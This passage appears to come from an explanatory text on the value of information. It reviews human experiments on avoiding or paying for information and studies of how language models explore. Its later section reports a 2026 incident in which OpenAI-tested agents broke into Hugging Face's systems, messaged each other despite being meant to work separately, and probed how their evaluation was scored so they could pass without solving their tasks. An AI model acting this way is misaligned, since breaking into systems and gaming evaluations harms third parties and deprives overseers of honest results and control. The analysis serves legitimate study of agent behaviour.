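In the previous two cases, people avoid bad news about themselves. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang tested in 2007 whether people also avoid learning how their choices affect others. In their experiment, one person chooses between option A, which pays her $6, and option B, which pays her $5. A coin toss has determined whether a second person gets $1 from A and $5 from B, or the reverse. The chooser can click a button to find out which, for free.

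Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the experiment with 54 students. They were concerned that some people hadn't clicked because clicking took effort and delayed their payment. Their choosers therefore had to open one of two folders, one that revealed the other person's payoffs and one that didn't. The procedure also kept the experimenters from knowing who had chosen what. These are the shares of people who gave up $1 so that the other person would get $5 instead of $1:

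| | Payoffs shown | Payoffs hidden unless the chooser looks |
|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 37% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% |

About half the choosers in each experiment didn't look. A purely selfish person has no reason to, since she will take A in any case. Suppose instead that a chooser values each dollar for the other person at w dollars of her own. When their interests conflict, B is better for her if 5 + 5w is more than 6 + w, or in other words if w is greater than 1/4. When their interests agree, she takes A. Without looking, she also takes A, so looking is worth

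½ × (4w − 1)

dollars to her if w is greater than 1/4, and nothing otherwise. This means that everyone who would choose B when shown a conflict has a reason to look. About three-quarters of people chose B when they could see the payoffs, so more of them should have looked than did.

Later work has found the same pattern. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people, found that 40 percent avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when they received it.

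One explanation is that people want to think well of themselves. According to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, some people are generous mainly because they feel they ought to be, and ignorance lets them keep the money without feeling like bad people. On this account, taking $6 while knowing that it costs someone else $4 is worse for them than taking $6 without knowing, so the evidence isn't free, as in Liza's case.

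Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this explanation with 4,626 people, most of them online and playing for smaller sums. In some versions of their experiment, the chooser's own payoff went to a third person. The chooser then had nothing to gain by being selfish, and no reason to stay ignorant in order to protect her self-image. Exley and Kessler also tried payoffs under which the two recipients' interests never conflicted, and a version in which people had to decide whether to look before they could choose an option. The shares who didn't look were:

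| Who received the payoffs | Share who did not look |
|---|---|
| The chooser and another person | 62% to 72% |
| Two other people | 41% to 55% |
| Two other people whose interests never conflict | 43% to 45% |
| The same, with a separate decision about whether to look | 20% |

Self-image therefore explained at most 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance in the original version. Many people failed to look even when they had no selfish reason to avoid the information and nobody's interests conflicted. They did care about the other players. When Exley and Kessler showed people these payoffs, 92 percent picked the option that gave one of the players more at no cost to anyone.

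That leaves confusion, inattention and laziness as possible reasons. Laziness fits Good's theorem if information that takes effort to get doesn't count as free. When interests never conflicted, looking gave the chooser an even chance of learning that she should switch options to give someone an extra 40 cents. If she values a stranger's money at a quarter of her own, looking is worth 5 cents to her, and she might reasonably decide that this isn't enough to justify reading another screen of instructions. A person who is confused or doesn't notice the option hasn't made that calculation, so we can infer little about what she wants from her failure to look.

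### Paying for news that won't change anything

People also do the opposite and pay for information they can't use. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap vacation in Hawaii. Among students told that they had passed, 54 percent would buy the vacation, as would 57 percent of those told that they had failed. In a third group, which didn't know the result, only 32 percent would buy it right away, while 61 percent would pay a nonrefundable $5 to keep the offer open until they found out.

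These percentages don't prove that anyone wasted money, because some students might have bought the vacation only after passing and others only after failing. Tversky and Shafir therefore asked another group what they would do after each result. Only about a third gave different answers for passing and failing, far fewer than the share willing to pay to wait. They suggested that a student who passes has a reason to celebrate and one who fails has a reason to recover, but a student who doesn't know the result has neither reason yet. Paying to wait for a result that wouldn't change the choice violates Savage's sure-thing principle. The students' choices were hypothetical, but Kfir Eliaz and Andrew Schotter later found that people would pay real money for information that made them feel more confident in a decision but couldn't change it.

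Huntington's disease may provide a real example. Oster and colleagues found that 30 percent of people who acknowledged having symptoms had taken the genetic test. In another data set, 75 percent of people who noticed symptoms before being tested then took a test to confirm the disease. So people at risk often avoid the test when it could help them plan, and are more likely to take it when they already know much of what it will show. But some of these tests probably had practical uses, and many people with clear signs of the disease still thought they might be healthy.

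Paying for useless information is consistent with Good's theorem, which only sets a lower limit on the value of free evidence, but it contradicts the further claim that people pay for evidence only when it could improve a later choice. Like the mycologist, someone who is curious or enjoys certainty wants knowledge for its own sake.

### Whether these cases refute the theorem

These studies can test the claim that people care only about practical results, revise their beliefs correctly and take every useful piece of free evidence. That claim is false, and in the payoff experiments it fails even for people who use the facts when given them. The studies can't refute the theorems, because behavior that violates a theorem's assumptions doesn't show that the theorem is wrong.

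We can always defend expected utility theory by assigning utility to knowledge or ignorance itself. If a person refuses a test, we say that she dreads the result, and if she pays for a useless one, we say that she is curious. If we had enough freedom to choose these utilities, the theory would fit any behavior and so would predict nothing. The explanation is useful only if we have other evidence for the utilities we add.

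If beliefs carry utility of their own, we would expect people to look at information more often when they think the news is good, and in two of the three investor studies above, they do. We would also expect people who avoid a test to protect their hopes to hold unrealistic beliefs, as those at risk of Huntington's disease did. An unusually high cost of testing could explain why so few people take the test, but not why someone with obvious symptoms thinks she is probably healthy.

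But the utility people get from their beliefs can't explain all avoidance of information. When nobody's interests conflicted, asking people to decide first whether to look cut avoidance from 45 to 20 percent, even though the change in layout gave them no new reason to want the information. So refusing to look doesn't always mean that a person prefers ignorance. Some people probably did prefer it, and others would have looked if asked clearly.

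### Whether language models explore

The same distinction matters for AI agents. An agent that doesn't look for useful information may have no reason to, or it may have failed to work out that looking would help. Researchers often study this with a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options that give rewards at unknown rates. Trying an unfamiliar option may bring a smaller reward now but can reveal a better option for later.

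Language models explored poorly in early tests. Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple bandit problems. Only GPT-4 explored reliably, and only when it reasoned step by step and received a summary of its past results instead of the raw record. This suggests that the models had trouble keeping track of the evidence in the other setups, which is a failure of competence.

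In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a different problem. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models to use a standard rule that gives a bonus to less-tried options. The models reasoned correctly 87 percent of the time, but even then they took the option with the best record so far 58 percent of the time and the one the rule recommended 21 percent of the time. They explored more after further training on their own reasoning, with rewards for good results. These models could work out that they should explore and weren't clearly opposed to learning, but they often didn't act on their conclusions. Good's proof rules this out by assuming that an agent will choose the act it calculates to be best.

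Seeking information also requires choosing the right question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems that each lacked one necessary fact and asked them to pick the question that would supply it. The models did well on school mathematics but chose correctly only 40 to 50 percent of the time in logic and planning. They often picked the wrong question even for problems they could solve when given the missing fact. Because the instructions told them to ask a question, these mistakes don't show whether the models would seek information unprompted.

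Developers have since replaced all these models with more capable ones, so we can't infer from these results how well current agents explore. The results do show that a model can be good at solving problems without being good at finding missing information.

*Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image* (Hua, 2026) is a registered study that gives a language model the choice from Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment. The model can reveal the other party's payoffs before it chooses, or leave them hidden. Hua plans 40 runs per condition, or 80 if an early check justifies it, and will compare several ways of prompting the model to reason. People will make the same choices and, in a separate part, judge how acceptable each choice is. The study is due to end in December 2026.

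Hua asks whether a system with no self-image to protect will still avoid the information. If the model avoids it, it may be imitating people, since its training data probably includes descriptions of this experiment. Or it may pick one of the first two options because they are in front of it, as some of Exley and Kessler's participants may have done. If the model always looks, it may value the other party's payoff, or it may just have learned that a good answer uses all the available facts.

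### Agents that investigated their own evaluation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a scientist from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be driven mainly by a wish to understand how the evaluation was scored, and less by a wish to steal the answers.

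This is what we would expect from the value of information. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and many agents were already very confident that theirs couldn't be done. A legitimate solution was therefore unlikely, but an agent that understood the scoring might find a way to pass without one. The agents valued this information according to their own beliefs, some of which were false. They wrongly thought that the scoring system would check whether they had found their answers in the intended way.

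The incident also went beyond what Good's theorem covers, because the information wasn't free. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to learn something useful to the others. An agent that wanted only to pass its own evaluation would have had little reason to do that. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents were generally inclined to help one another, so the goal of passing doesn't fully explain their behavior.

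One incident shows that AI agents can go to great lengths for knowledge that nobody told them to seek. It also fits Omohundro's prediction that systems would be motivated to break in to get information. Unlike those in the 2024 bandit experiments, these agents had no apparent difficulty noticing that they lacked an important fact or continuing to search for it.

It provides much less support for the claim that almost any goal favors knowledge. The agents all had nearly the same goal, and anyone who wants to pass a test has an obvious use for information about how it is marked. They also influenced one another. Of 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90 percent quickly joined in after reading what others had written, so they shouldn't be counted as hundreds of independent cases. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators analyzed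 only those that used the message board, so we can't tell from their figures how often an agent in this position starts looking for such information.

The investigators inferred the agents' motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down, which may not reveal everything that caused their behavior. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report, but they said the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their work did not cover earlier incidents during training.

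Bostrom's argument is about agents that seek knowledge because it serves their goals, but a habit learned in training could produce the same behavior. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR thinks a root cause investigation should answer, including whether specific training runs had reinforced the misbehavior. If training had rewarded agents for finding weaknesses in how their work was scored, they could have learned to look for them habitually. Such an agent might investigate any scoring system it met without considering whether the knowledge would be useful.

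### Telling inability from unwillingness

An experimenter can use the forager's mushroom example to test for this difference. Her 80 percent test is worth 3.4, so an agent with her probabilities and utilities should buy it at a price of 3 and refuse it at 4. If the agent refuses at 3, the experimenter can ask it to calculate the test's value. A wrong answer suggests that the agent lacks competence. If the answer is right and the agent still refuses, it may have the same gap between reasoning and action as the Gemma models, or it may have a goal that the stated utilities leave out.

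The experimenter can also give the agent the result even if the agent doesn't ask for it. An agent that ignores the result may not care about the outcome or may not understand the evidence. An agent that uses it well but never asks for it resembles the people who chose generously when shown the payoffs but didn't look when given the choice. Putting the decision to look on a separate screen, as Exley and Kessler did, would help show whether the agent had overlooked the option.

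If an agent seeks too much information, the experimenter can replace the test with the 51 percent test, which is worth nothing to the forager. An agent that wants information only to choose better should refuse to give up even a little for it. If the agent understands this and still gives something up, it may be curious or following a habit from training. To tell which, the experimenter would need to know what its training had rewarded.
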